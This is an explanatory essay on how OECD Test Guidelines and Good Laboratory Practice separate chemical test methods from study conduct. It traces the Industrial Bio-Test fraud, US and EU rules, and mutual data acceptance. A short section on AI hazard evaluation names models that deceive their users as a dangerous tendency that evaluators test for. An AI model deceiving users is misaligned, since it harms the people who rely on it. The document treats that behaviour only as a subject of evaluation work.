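# OECD Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice: separate rules for the test and for its conduct, and whether AI hazard evaluation could use them

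## The four decisions behind a chemical safety study

A chemical safety study is an experiment on a substance whose results go to a government regulator. Toxicologists feed the substance to rats, put it on cultured skin or dissolve it in water where small animals live, and record what happens. Most of these studies look for hazards, the kinds of harm a substance can cause, such as cancer, eye damage or the death of fish. Risk depends on both the hazard and how much of the substance reaches people or wildlife, so regulators need hazard data before they can estimate risk.

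Laboratories in most industrial countries do this work under two sets of rules from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The Test Guidelines are methods that OECD members have agreed on, each for one kind of chemical test. Each guideline sets out how to design the experiment and when its result is valid. There are more than 160, covering physical properties such as boiling point and effects on health or the environment. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) are a quality system for how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report safety studies, whatever the test. Governments that adhere to the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) must accept, for their own assessments, data that a laboratory in another adhering country produced under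 both sets of rules. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* reports that around 1,000 new chemicals enter the market each year, so regulators have good reason to avoid requiring repeat tests.

### Who commissions, runs, inspects and reads a study

A company that wants to sell a chemical normally has to supply the evidence about it. In the EU, this duty comes from the main chemicals law, REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), whose Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". In the United States, pesticide makers must generate the data before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will license a product (EPA, *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration*).

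Under GLP, the party that commissions, supports or submits a study is called the sponsor. Some sponsors hire an outside laboratory and others use their own. The definition in EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) expressly covers a laboratory that both initiates and conducts a study. Either way, the regulator relies on an experiment that it did not observe and that an interested party paid for.

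One person in the laboratory, the Study Director, is responsible for the overall conduct of the study and for its final report. Quality assurance staff, who take no part in conducting that study, inspect the work and compare the report with the original records. They report to the laboratory's management, so they are independent of the study but not of the laboratory. A national compliance monitoring authority provides outside inspection by visiting laboratories and auditing studies. The finished report goes to the receiving authority, the regulator that judges what the result means. One agency can hold both government roles. For US pesticides, both EPA and the Food and Drug Administration can inspect the laboratory, and EPA also decides whether the product may be sold.

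### Four decisions under one word

More than one set of rules applies to testing a chemical, as an order from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) shows. In one case, ECHA's *Decision on a Compliance Check* gave companies until 16 July 2026 to submit, among other things, a study of short-term toxicity to aquatic invertebrates. ECHA put two references in brackets after that request. One is Annex VII, section 9.1.1 of REACH, which requires the companies to provide the data. The other is OECD Test Guideline 202, which sets out the method. The laboratory puts water fleas in water containing different concentrations of the substance and counts how many stop swimming. A company could satisfy both references on paper and still keep very poor records, and neither reference covers how concerning a given count is.

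| Decision | What settles it | In the water flea study |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards need data | A data requirement in national or EU law | Short-term toxicity to aquatic invertebrates |
| How the test is designed | A Test Guideline or an agency's own protocol | OECD Test Guideline 202 |
| How the study is run and recorded | GLP | A signed study plan, independent checks, archived records |
| What the result means | The receiving authority | Whether the substance is harmful enough to call for action |

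Test Guidelines cover how to design an experiment, and GLP covers how to organise and document the work. National law decides what a company must investigate, so the popular shorthand that Test Guidelines cover *what* to test is wrong. The OECD warns that its guidelines "should not be confused with data requirements", which it leaves to national authorities. EPA made the same point about the guidelines it wrote for the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US law on industrial chemicals. Placing them in the federal code "does not by itself impose obligations upon any person"; the obligation arises only when a separate test rule refers to them. A country could therefore adopt every Test Guideline and require no tests. Companies can also run guideline studies that no law demands, as some detergent makers do because conformity helps them sell their products.

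Under REACH, data requirements grow with the quantity of a substance that a company makes or imports each year. In the consolidated text issued in September 2015 (European Union, 2015), a company at one tonne must supply the basic information in Annex VII, or a reduced set for some substances already on the market. At 10 tonnes it must add the information in Annex VIII. At 100 tonnes it must also propose tests to provide the information in Annex IX, and at 1,000 tonnes it must do the same for Annex X. Lawmakers ask for more data at higher quantities because more people and rivers are likely to be exposed, although the substance itself is no more toxic.

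A company can sometimes meet a requirement for hazard data without running the test in the matching Test Guideline. Article 13(1) of REACH lets companies supply the information by other means if they meet certain conditions. For example, they can use computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure, or data on closely related substances. For human toxicity, they must avoid tests on vertebrate animals whenever possible.

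Interpretation is the decision that governments have kept most firmly to themselves. A country that adheres to the 1981 agreement must accept a qualifying study from abroad, but how it interprets the results is, in the OECD's words, "its own prerogative". Two regulators can read the same report, agree that the laboratory followed the right method and kept good records, and still reach different conclusions about the chemical. In the EU, the company interprets the results first, and the authorities can then disagree. At 10 tonnes a year or more, Article 14 of REACH requires the company to write a chemical safety assessment that starts with the hazards and, if the substance falls into certain hazard classes, goes on to exposure and risk.

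### Two adjacent paragraphs of REACH

The line between method and conduct is easiest to see in Article 13 of REACH, which covers method in paragraph 3 and conduct in paragraph 4. Under Article 13(3) in the 2015 text, a company that needs tests to generate information on a substance's intrinsic properties must conduct them "in accordance with the test methods laid down in a Commission Regulation", or with other international methods that the European Commission or ECHA recognises as appropriate. Article 13(4) requires laboratories to carry out toxicological and ecotoxicological tests and analyses "in compliance with the principles of good laboratory practice", or with another international standard that the Commission or ECHA recognises as equivalent. It also requires them to follow the EU's law on laboratory animals where it applies.

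Article 13(3) covers tests of intrinsic properties in general, including physical and chemical ones, while Article 13(4) covers only toxicological and ecotoxicological work. A laboratory that measures a melting point for a REACH registration therefore needs a recognised method, but Article 13(4) does not require the measurement to follow GLP. This difference in scope suggests that the method requirement and the GLP requirement are separate rules.

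REACH also allows more flexibility in the choice of test method than in how the test is conducted. A company may use a method outside the recognised list if it meets the conditions in Annex XI. For conduct, Article 13(4) allows other international standards recognised as equivalent to GLP, but according to the European Commission, none has been recognised so far.

The test methods are in a separate regulation from 2008, which the European Commission amends as the OECD issues new guidelines. After *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573* (2025), the entry for serious eye damage and eye irritation listed nine OECD guidelines for tests without live animals, including tests on cattle corneas, isolated chicken eyes and reconstructed human tissue. One hazard can thus have many recognised methods that serve different purposes. Some identify chemicals that cause serious damage, and others identify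 those that need no warning label. Choosing among them takes scientific judgement, which a data requirement cannot provide and GLP is not meant to provide.

### Separate documents for US pesticides

American pesticide law makes the division even plainer, because the rules are in different places. Part 158 of Title 40 of the federal code, EPA's *Data Requirements for Pesticides* (2007), lists the data that an applicant must supply. Part 160 contains the GLP standards, and EPA publishes its test guidelines outside both parts. The scope clause of Part 158, in the text of July 2026, limits that part to one of the four decisions. It excludes study protocols, methodology, standards for conducting or reporting tests, and any account of how EPA evaluates the data or reaches its decisions.

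An applicant looks up the product's use in the tables of Part 158, which cover twelve general use patterns, such as food crops grown outdoors or indoor uses away from food. The column for that pattern marks each type of study as required, conditionally required or not required. Notes explain the conditions, which can depend on the product's chemistry, the expected exposure of wildlife or the results of earlier tests. EPA can waive a requirement that makes no sense for a particular product, and it can demand data that the tables don't list.

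The rules on conduct bind applicants much more strictly than the rules on method. Applicants "must adhere" to GLP when they conduct studies, but they may use any appropriate protocol that serves the purpose of the guideline and yields data of suitable quality. Departing from a suggested protocol "will not invalidate a test if another appropriate methodology is used". For industrial chemicals, EPA's *About Test Guidelines for Pesticides and Toxic Substances* explains that the agency may turn a version of a guideline into a binding rule when it orders tests under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The same kind of document can therefore be advice under one statute and law under another, depending on the rule that invokes it.

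GLP is mandatory, but EPA can still accept a study that fell short of it. The applicant must describe all the differences in a signed statement, and EPA may then refuse to treat the data as reliable. If a laboratory or sponsor refuses inspection, EPA will not rely on its data to support an application, though the applicant must still submit the results if another law requires it.

When EPA decides whether a study satisfies a data requirement, it assesses design and conduct separately. For design, it checks whether the scientists used generally accepted methods, took enough measurements for statistical reliability and included enough controls. For conduct, it checks whether they followed the design, observed GLP and got reproducible results. It then considers whether the data serve the purpose of the requirement. A study that follows an OECD method may not satisfy the requirement. EPA describes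 its guidelines as harmonised with the OECD's, but it cautions in Part 158 that some OECD standards, including those on test duration and choice of species, are less restrictive than its own.

The four decisions are a good guide to which rule governs what, but the documents overlap in places. EPA's guidelines contain advice on reporting, which GLP also covers. The US version of GLP makes the study director responsible for interpreting results as well as documenting them, although EPA still makes the regulatory decision. Part 158 contains little on evaluation, but it does list seven criteria for flagging worrying results. One is a statistically significant increase in any type of tumour in a treated group compared with the untreated animals. The applicant must sign a statement saying whether the study meets the criteria.

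The vocabulary is more confusing than any of this, because "protocol" has two meanings. In Part 158 it means a test method, and the rule even refers to "OECD protocols". In Part 160 it means the document that the study director signs before one particular study begins. The OECD calls that document a study plan, as Wilder points out in *Principles of GLP*, a set of industry training slides. Wilder also describes GLP as "a quality management system not scientific management", which is about right, because GLP requires the study plan to name the test method but leaves the choice of method to others.

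### AI hazard evaluation

AI developers and outside evaluators also run hazard evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving its users. Evaluators often use a test suite, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, to test different models in the same way. The score also depends on elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt without tools may succeed when it has a hundred attempts and can run its own code. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the evaluators failed to elicit it.

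## From the 1970s to 1981: separate rules for method and conduct, joined by one agreement

If a toxicology report records no tumours, the substance may be harmless, or the laboratory may have lost the animals that would have shown the harm. A low score on an AI evaluation is open to the same kind of doubt. In the early 1970s, American regulators could seldom tell which explanation was right, because they read finished reports and rarely saw the laboratories or their records. GLP began when inspectors started checking both.

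### What inspectors found at Industrial Bio-Test

The best-known case is Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract testing firm in Northbrook, Illinois. Joseph Calandra founded it in 1953, and its clients came to include nearly every major American chemical and drug maker, the Pentagon and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Faking It*, Schneider's spring 1983 investigation, puts the firm's output at 22,000 toxicology studies over a quarter of a century. It also repeats, without giving a source, an estimate that IBT conducted between 35 and 40 percent of all toxicology tests in the country, though that figure may cover only tests at private laboratories. Many products depended on the firm's honesty, since auditors found that companies had used more than 10,000 of its studies to register products for the American market.

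FDA investigators uncovered the problems in 1976. Technicians later told federal investigators that a faulty watering system in one animal room, which staff called the Swamp, sprayed the cages and left four inches of water on the floor. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. In one two-year study of more than 200 animals in that room, mortality reached 80 percent. Elsewhere in the building, research animals escaped and bred with wild rodents, and technicians hunted them with bottles of chloroform. According to a technician's testimony, the fumes from one hunt killed about 50 caged mice that were part of a study, and the study continued.

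Conditions like these would have ruined the data even if everyone had reported them honestly, and the paperwork was worse. In April 1971 IBT began two long-term mouse studies for Chemagro, which wanted to sell an insecticide called Nemacur and a herbicide called Sencor. Chemagro planned for IBT to feed two groups of mice for 18 months and to feed a further group a substance known to cause cancer, to confirm that these mice could develop tumours.

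IBT killed the mice after 14 months and did not tell Chemagro until 1977. According to Schneider, so many had died early that Paul Wright, the head of rat toxicology, ordered 1,000 replacements and told the technician in charge not to record them. Philip Smith, who wrote up the studies, testified that Wright gave him a table showing almost no early deaths. Too few of the cancer-control mice had survived to use, so IBT used a control group from another company's study. Those mice had had the carcinogen benzidine painted on their skin, not added to their food. Smith said that a manager worked out a dietary dose that seemed comparable, and that he recalculated the figures and put them in the report.

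A Canadian regulator became suspicious and asked for the complete raw data on mouse deaths. Smith spent at least 60 percent of his time over the next four or five months inventing an animal numbering system to match the false table. IBT sent the result in December 1973, and the Canadians accepted it.

Witnesses gave these accounts before the trial, and the defendants denied the charges. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government (EPA, 1983). Calandra had left the trial for heart surgery.

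FDA and EPA audited different sets of studies, so their counts of invalid studies differ. According to Seaton's FDA slides (2017), FDA audited 867 studies and invalidated 618, or 71 percent, for "numerous discrepancies between the study conduct and data". *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983) reports EPA's count as 801 invalid tests on a group of 140 chemicals. EPA gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to deal with the gaps or face suspension. The two sets may overlap, so adding the counts could include some studies twice. Neither count gives a failure rate for all 22,000 studies, because auditors examined only a fraction of them.

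### Why better test methods would not have helped

Chemagro's plan was a reasonable experiment, with a fixed duration, a group for each product and a check that the mice were susceptible to cancer. Requiring 24 months instead of 18, or twice as many mice, would not have solved the problem at IBT, because the firm could have ignored the stricter plan too. Outsiders had no way to check that the reported experiment had actually taken place as described, and no single person had to answer for any difference. The rule FDA issued in 1978 addressed both gaps.

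| What happened at IBT | What FDA's 1978 rule required |
|---|---|
| Staff replaced dead mice and kept no record of it | Individual identification of animals in long studies; prompt, dated and signed entries |
| The firm ended studies early without telling the sponsor | A signed reason for every change of plan; start and completion dates in the report |
| A control group came from a different experiment | Quality assurance staff who compare the report with the raw data |
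| Smith could find no blood and urine results for the last months of a drug study | An archive of all raw data |
| Managers dictated figures to a junior writer | One study director who is responsible for the study and signs the report |

Everything in the right-hand column except the marking of animals would apply to a test on bacteria as well as to a test on mice, so one set of conduct rules can serve many methods.

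The signature matters. Wilce's *Poison Papers Reveal EPA Collusion With Chemical Industry* reports, from the transcript of an EPA meeting, that IBT had stopped signing its reports and that nobody could vouch that they matched the raw data. The article is advocacy, but this detail fits the testimony, in which the person who wrote the Chemagro reports had not run the studies and the managers who supplied the numbers could leave the writing to him.

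Record-keeping rules make fraud harder, but not impossible. Smith's invented mouse numbers were a forged record, and they passed inspection on paper. Under GLP, a forger has to falsify far more, because many people sign and date entries as the work proceeds, quality assurance staff keep their own records, and an inspector can ask to see the archive and the animals.

EPA also treated conduct and method as separate questions when it decided which IBT studies it could still use. An undated account, apparently by EPA itself, describes three kinds of review. In the validation review, reviewers checked whether the raw data supported the final report. If the study was valid, or at least reliable enough to supplement other data, they then checked whether it met the agency's guidelines for studies of its type. In the data gap review, EPA then searched everything on file for the chemical to see which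 invalid studies the company needed to replace.

The sequence makes sense, because there is little point in judging the design of an experiment whose data were made up. It also shows that honest records were not enough, since a study could pass validation and still fall short of the guidelines. The searches for data gaps were so slow that EPA abandoned them in April 1982. From then on, it presumed that every invalid study needed replacing unless the company persuaded it otherwise.

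### FDA writes a rule about conduct

GLP had causes besides IBT, although short histories often present IBT as the only one. *Regulation of animal care and research* describes a limited series of laboratory inspections in 1975, the year before investigators uncovered the fraud at IBT. FDA found careless experiments, badly trained employees, and data that nobody had reviewed or that was missing from reports. Some sponsors had hired outside laboratories and never checked the figures in the final reports. Congress responded by giving the agency 600 new positions and $16 million.

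The FDA proposed its GLP regulations on 19 November 1976 and issued the final rule on 22 December 1978, as Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule took effect on 20 June 1979. It requires each study to have a written protocol stating its purpose and design, but lets scientists choose the design.

FDA stopped there because the fault it had found was in how laboratories carried out their experiments, and a list of approved experiments would not have corrected it. Looking back on the 1976 proposal, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) says that inspections had revealed "problems in the conduct of some nonclinical laboratory studies" (studies without human subjects). In many instances the problems were so severe that the agency could not rely on the studies for its decisions.

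The breadth of the rule also made it impractical to include test methods. In May 1979 FDA held briefings in Washington, Chicago and San Francisco for about 800 people, and it published its answers to about 300 questions in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979). Asked whether the rule applied to the same degree to short, medium and long studies, FDA replied that it applied equally to all of them, although quality assurance staff could inspect short ones less often. The same text therefore had to govern a test of a single large dose, a 90-day feeding study, a two-year cancer study and tests on microorganisms for genetic damage. No one method could serve all of these, and if FDA had written a method for each into Part 58, it would have had to amend the rule whenever toxicologists improved one.

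Whether GLP applied to a study depended on the study's purpose. FDA covered studies that estimated a product's safety and that a company meant to submit to the agency. A single-dose test that would otherwise be covered was exempt if the company ran it to pick the most promising of several candidate products. Pilot studies to find suitable doses were also exempt, as were studies meant to improve the design of a later one. Scientists could therefore work out a method under looser rules and then apply GLP to the later safety study. The company still had to submit its dose-finding studies, so it could not use the exemption to hide them.

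When university laboratories asked about their special problems, FDA answered that it expected the same compliance from everyone, because decisions about product safety matter equally whoever does the study. A sponsor that hired a contract laboratory remained ultimately responsible for the quality and integrity of the work. Even if the contractor had its own quality assurance unit, the sponsor had to satisfy itself that the staff, facilities and checking procedures were adequate, and then review the final report for consistency.

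All this cost money, though FDA had not estimated how much. It did pass on an estimate from the president of a large contract laboratory, who said that the price of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years. The president attributed half of the increase to GLP, 30 percent to the larger numbers of animals in current protocols, and the rest to inflation. On those figures, GLP added about $85,000 to each study and the larger numbers of animals added about $51,000. Method and conduct both cost money, and these figures suggest that conduct may cost more, though they are one executive's guess and the executive had a reason to complain.

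By 1984 FDA had some doubts about whether so much regulation was necessary. It believed that the problems from before 1976 had been "the exception rather than the rule". Of the inspection reports it had evaluated since 1976, 72 percent showed few or no substantial departures from GLP, 23 percent showed minor to significant ones that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4 percent showed major ones. These figures are good evidence that laboratories could comply, but weak evidence of how they had behaved before 1976, because by the time of these inspections everyone knew what the inspectors would look for.

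FDA also found that its conduct rule sometimes prescribed technique. The 1978 text required laboratories to refrigerate perishable feed and supplies, although drying or controlled humidity preserves some materials better. In 1984 the agency proposed to require only "appropriate means". It similarly proposed that quality assurance staff, who had been inspecting every phase of a study on rigid schedules, instead identify the critical phases and set a reasonable timetable. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) completed the revision and significantly changed the requirements for quality assurance and protocol preparation. Conduct rules can evidently accumulate technical detail that belongs elsewhere and later has to be removed.

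### The Toxic Substances Control Act puts everything in one phrase

Congress took a different approach to industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which became law in October 1976, a few weeks before FDA proposed GLP. The Act allowed EPA to order companies to test a chemical, and each order had to include "standards for the development of test data". The Act originally defined these standards to cover the health and environmental effects the company had to study and any analysis of the data. To the extent needed to make the data reliable and adequate, the standards also covered how the data were to be developed, the test protocol or methodology, and any other requirements.

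This definition covers three of the four decisions behind a chemical study: which hazards need data, how to design the test and how to run it. There is a case for combining them, because a company ordered to test a chemical needs to know all three and can find them in a single document. By defining the term broadly, Congress also left EPA free to set whatever requirements a particular chemical called for.

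Archiving rules are the same for every substance, so as the number of chemicals grew, EPA would have to repeat them in every order. Test methods also go out of date faster than rules on signatures. The Act required EPA to review the adequacy of its standards at least once every 12 months, which was sensible for methods but would be a nuisance for laboratories if it meant reopening their record-keeping rules each year as well.

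The definition allowed EPA to combine method and conduct in one text but did not require it to. In 1979 the agency proposed GLP standards alongside general test standards for health effects. It later gave up on binding general standards for methods and issued its non-binding guidelines instead. GLP became a separate regulation. In November 1983 EPA announced GLP standards under both the Toxic Substances Control Act and the pesticide law, and in 1985 it put its guidelines for industrial chemicals in separate parts of the federal code.

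In its 1983 announcement of the new standards, EPA said it had proposed them after learning of the allegations about IBT. By then it had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of those pesticides needed lengthy retesting. The standards covered laboratory administration, the management of test animals, documentation and data handling. EPA described them as consistent with FDA's.

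Consistency mattered because the same contract laboratory might test a drug for FDA, a weedkiller under the pesticide law and a solvent under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The three studies would differ in method. If they had also differed in who signed what and how long records had to be kept, the laboratory would have needed three systems of paperwork, and its staff would have made mistakes. The American rules never became identical to each other or to the OECD's, but they were close enough to set out side by side. As late as June 2004, FDA published a chart comparing its own rules, EPA's rules and the OECD Principles (FDA, 2004).

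### The OECD's expert groups, 1978 to 1980

Companies that sold abroad faced the same duplication between countries. If two governments demanded different methods for the same hazard, a company had to pay for two experiments. Governments had their own reason to want common rules, as the Chemagro affair illustrates. Canada was relying on IBT, a laboratory in Illinois that Canadian officials did not control. When they asked for the raw data, IBT made it up.

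In September 1978 the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, set up a Special Programme on the Control of Chemicals. Different people worked on the test methods and on the rules for conduct. Several expert groups drafted the methods, each for its own field, such as physical and chemical properties, effects on wildlife, or short-term and long-term effects on health. Another group, led by the United States, wrote the Principles of GLP, starting from FDA's 1976 proposal.

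The OECD gives two dates for the GLP group, 1978 in its background note to the 1981 Decision and 1979 to 1980 in the preface to the Principles. Most likely, the OECD created the group in 1978 and the experts did most of the drafting over the next two years. By the time the Council acted, member countries were already applying both the Test Guidelines and the Principles provisionally.

Different people could write the rules for method and the rules for conduct because the two require different knowledge. Someone who knows how many water fleas a test needs and how long it should run may not know how a laboratory should archive its records. The GLP group drew on "common managerial and scientific practices", and its text had to make sense to laboratories that did not work with water fleas.

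### The 1981 Decision, clause by clause

The Council adopted the Decision on 12 May 1981. According to its preamble, the aims were to protect people and the environment, ease trade in chemicals, reduce the cost of testing, and make better use of "scarce test facilities and specialist manpower". The operative text is barely a page long and has two parts.

Part I is legally binding. Its first clause imposes a duty to accept data that meet both sets of rules, "for purposes of assessment" and for other uses related to protecting people and the environment. The OECD's slogan for this is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere".

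The second clause of Part I defines the Test Guidelines and the Principles as those the Council has adopted, so a government cannot call its own method an OECD guideline and require other countries to accept the results. The definition also extends the duty of acceptance to new guidelines as the Council adopts them, so countries do not need to renegotiate Part I. The remaining clauses require the OECD's Environment Committee to review what countries do under the Decision and to continue putting it into practice.

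Part II begins with a recommendation, which is not legally binding, that member countries apply the Test Guidelines and the Principles when they test chemicals. So a government must accept a qualifying study from abroad, but the Decision does not force it to make its own laboratories follow either set of rules. A laboratory that uses another method or keeps its records differently may satisfy its own government, but other countries have no duty to accept its work. This gives a company with customers in ten countries a strong commercial reason to follow the OECD's rules at home.

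The rest of Part II treats method and conduct differently. For the Test Guidelines, the Council asked for an updating mechanism so that experts could revise old methods and add new ones. It evidently expected methods to go out of date. For GLP, it asked for work on "internationally-harmonized approaches to assuring compliance". Its main worry about conduct was whether laboratories would do as they had promised, which is for inspectors to check.

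Annex I covers the Test Guidelines and Annex II covers the Principles of GLP. Both are "integral parts" of the Decision. Annex I is essentially a reference to a collection that the OECD publishes separately, followed by a list of amendments. Annex II prints the Principles in full, with the 1997 revision now replacing the original text.

### Why acceptance needs both annexes

If the Council had asked only for GLP, a regulator might have received a thoroughly documented study that used an unfamiliar species for an unusual length of time. The regulator could have trusted that the laboratory did what it reported, but might not have been able to compare the result with results for other chemicals or tell whether the test would have detected the hazard. A duty to accept such studies would have obliged regulators to accept whatever method a foreign laboratory chose.

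If the Council had asked only for the Test Guidelines, a regulator would receive a report that described a familiar method and would have to trust that the laboratory had followed it. IBT's reports had also described plausible experiments. A regulator can send inspectors to a laboratory in its own country but has no such power over one abroad, so a duty to accept foreign data is dangerous without some assurance about how the tests were conducted. The preface to the Principles of GLP states that "comparable quality of test data" is the basis for mutual acceptance.

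The two annexes cover different kinds of failure, so following one more carefully does not make up for failing to meet the other. A study that meets only one can still have value, and governments are free to accept it, but they have not promised to.

### Why a country must accept a study but may read it as it likes

"Accept" has a narrow meaning in the Decision. If an Indian laboratory runs a water flea study under Test Guideline 202 and GLP, a German regulator must use the study in its assessment and cannot require that it be repeated in Germany. The regulator may still ask for a fish study, if German or EU law requires one, or conclude that the substance is too dangerous to sell.

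One reason for dividing the work here is that repeating a test in a second laboratory, with another few hundred rats, usually adds little except cost. Governments reading the same report may still have good grounds to reach their own views, since one country's farmers may spray more of the product or its voters may tolerate less risk. Governments would also have been far less likely to sign an agreement that let a foreign agency decide which pesticides they must allow.

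The aftermath of IBT shows how much national decisions can differ. Schneider reports that by early 1983, Sweden had banned eight pesticides supported by IBT data. Canada had studied the IBT data on 113 pesticides, banned six and restricted the fungicide captan. The United States had suspended the herbicide Silvex and cancelled most uses of two other products. The comparison is imperfect, because these governments were reacting to bad data and may have had other evidence as well, but they were dealing with much the same files from one laboratory.

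### Who belongs, and what the agreement saves

The 1981 text covers only OECD member countries. A Council decision in 1997 opened the system to others, and the non-members that have joined include India, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, Singapore and Malaysia. A newcomer starts as a provisional member and must accept qualifying studies from the others immediately. But the others need not accept its studies until the OECD has evaluated its system for inspecting laboratories, an understandable precaution after IBT.

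Mutual acceptance saves money because nobody has to repeat tests for each country. A long-term rat study cost about $250,000 in 1979. If three countries each demanded their own version, a company would pay about $750,000 for essentially the same information, instead of paying for one study. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than EUR 309 million a year, and its current page on chemical testing gives a figure of EUR 410 million.

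The OECD states the 2019 estimate alongside the Decision without showing the calculation. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how many countries would have demanded repeat tests without the agreement, for how many chemicals and at what price. The true saving is smaller if governments would often have accepted each other's data anyway, and could be much larger if they would have used testing rules to keep out foreign products. The newer figure is about a third higher than the older one, but without the calculations it is impossible to say how much of the rise reflects fewer repeat tests and how much reflects more expensive ones.

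## From 1989 to 1997: one study taken through both sets of rules

The 1981 Decision required governments to accept foreign studies that followed GLP, but it gave them no way to check whether a foreign laboratory had followed it. A signed statement from the laboratory would not have been enough, since IBT's managers would presumably have signed one. In 1983 the OECD Council recommended basic features for national inspection schemes. A working group from 17 countries then developed the details, and on 2 October 1989 the Council made inspection compulsory.

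### The 1989 act on compliance monitoring

The OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) reprints the act, whose full name is the Council Decision-Recommendation on Compliance with Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The act is called a "Decision-Recommendation" because some of its clauses bind governments and others only advise them.

The binding clauses apply to member countries whose laboratories test chemicals under GLP for health or environmental assessments. Each country must set up procedures for monitoring compliance and name at least one authority to run them. It must also require laboratory managers to declare, where applicable, that a study followed GLP. The Council recommended its detailed inspection guides but did not require them, so countries could adapt them to their own legal systems.

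Inspectors check the laboratory through facility inspections and its studies through study audits. In a facility inspection, they visit the site, examine its management and procedures, interview key technical staff and assess the quality of its data. In a study audit, they compare one study's original records with its report and check whether staff followed the study plan.

A routine visit includes a general inspection and an audit of one or more studies. A busy laboratory may complete hundreds of studies between visits, so inspectors will not have compared most of its reports with the raw data. Governments mainly trust the laboratory, based on a sample of its work. If a regulator finds something odd in a submitted study, it can ask for a special audit of that study.

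Unlike quality assurance staff, inspectors must not have any financial or other interest in the laboratory, the studies they audit or the companies that sponsor those studies.

If inspectors find only minor departures from GLP, the laboratory must correct them, and the authority may then issue a statement that the laboratory complies. For serious departures, the authority can require the laboratory to attach a statement of the faults to its study reports, remove the laboratory from the national programme or, where the law allows, go to court. It can also recommend that a regulator reject a study. According to *GLP test facilities*, by the Dutch inspectorate IGJ, when the inspectorate cannot confirm a laboratory's GLP status, it tells GLP authorities at home and abroad that they should refuse the results.

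In many countries the monitoring authority and the regulator are separate bodies, according to OECD guidance reprinted with a Japanese translation by the Japan Society of Quality Assurance (JSQA, 2022). The guidance allows regulators to handle GLP questions during a routine review without consulting the inspectors.

Germany's monitoring programme shows how much work an inspectorate involves. *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026), from the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), reports that the programme covers 143 national test facilities and three international ones. BfR houses a national GLP office and shares the monitoring with 16 state authorities. They have carried out almost 2,000 inspections since August 1990, or about 55 a year. If the number of laboratories has stayed roughly constant, each one has been inspected every two and a half to three years.

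### How countries check each other's inspectors

The second part of the act requires a country to accept another's assurance that a study followed GLP, provided the other country monitors its laboratories, exchanges information about how it does so, and answers justified questions about a particular laboratory or study. The Government of Canada reads this as narrowing the 1981 Decision, so that the duty to accept data now covers only data from countries with a monitoring authority. The British guidance *Selection and use of GLP test sites located outside the UK* applies the same reasoning to individual laboratories, so nobody has to accept data from a site that its national authority does not periodically inspect.

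Under the guides, each authority also sends the others an annual list of the laboratories it has inspected, with the types of test each one performs and whether it is in compliance, not in compliance or pending. If regulators reject a study for serious GLP faults, the authorities should tell each other without waiting for the annual list, because several governments may be reviewing the same study. A government can also request an audit in another country and ask for its own inspectors to attend.

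None of this tests whether a country's inspectors are any good. The 1989 act provides for written information and, if a government is still unconvinced, for consultation. The OECD has since added visits. Evaluators examine each national programme on site every ten years, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, and in 2022 they visited seven, including those of Korea, India and the US Environmental Protection Agency. They visited Switzerland in November 2024. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *GLP-Newsletter 2025* (2025) records that the OECD's GLP working group approved the evaluators' report in April 2025 after a few minor questions and found no deviations from the OECD's guidance. An inspectorate that lost its staff soon after a visit could go unexamined for most of the ten years before the next one.

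Until a country passes an evaluation, other countries need not accept its data, even if it is an OECD member. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data* lists Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg among the members that have not passed. A country can also pass for only some types of product. Argentina's full adherence covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products that kill pests or germs), but not medicines.

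### The Principles of GLP as revised in 1997

The inspectors were still checking laboratories against the 1981 text. A new expert group revised it in 1995 and 1996, and in 1997 the Council adopted the revised version, which is still in force.

The Principles have ten sections, from the organisation of the laboratory to the storage of records. They also cover studies shared by several laboratories, which had become common. JSQA's *Requesting and Carrying Out Inspections and Study Audits in Another Country* (2021) explains that toxicology studies were being shared as well as field trials. The Study Director can have a Principal Investigator at another site run a defined part of the study. The Study Director still approves the study plan and the final report and is responsible for the whole study, so the laboratories cannot shift responsibility to each other.

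The OECD adopted its current method for the bacterial reverse mutation test in the same year, on 21 July 1997. Biologists usually call it the Ames test, after the biochemist Bruce Ames. The OECD's *Detailed review paper on the miniaturised versions of the bacterial reverse gene mutation test* describes it as the most widely used test outside a living animal for mutagenicity, the capacity to cause mutations. The test is short and cheap, and a single study is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

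| Decision in an Ames study | Rule | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which bacteria to use | Test Guideline 471 | At least five strains |
| How many concentrations to test | Test Guideline 471 | At least five that give usable counts |
| How many plates at each concentration | Test Guideline 471 | Three, or two with a scientific reason |
| Whether to add liver enzymes | Test Guideline 471 | Tests both with and without them |
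| Which controls to include | Test Guideline 471 | Negative and positive controls for every strain |
| What counts as a positive result | Test Guideline 471 | A dose-related or reproducible rise in colonies |
| Who answers for the study | GLP | One Study Director |
| When the design becomes fixed | GLP | When the Study Director signs the study plan |
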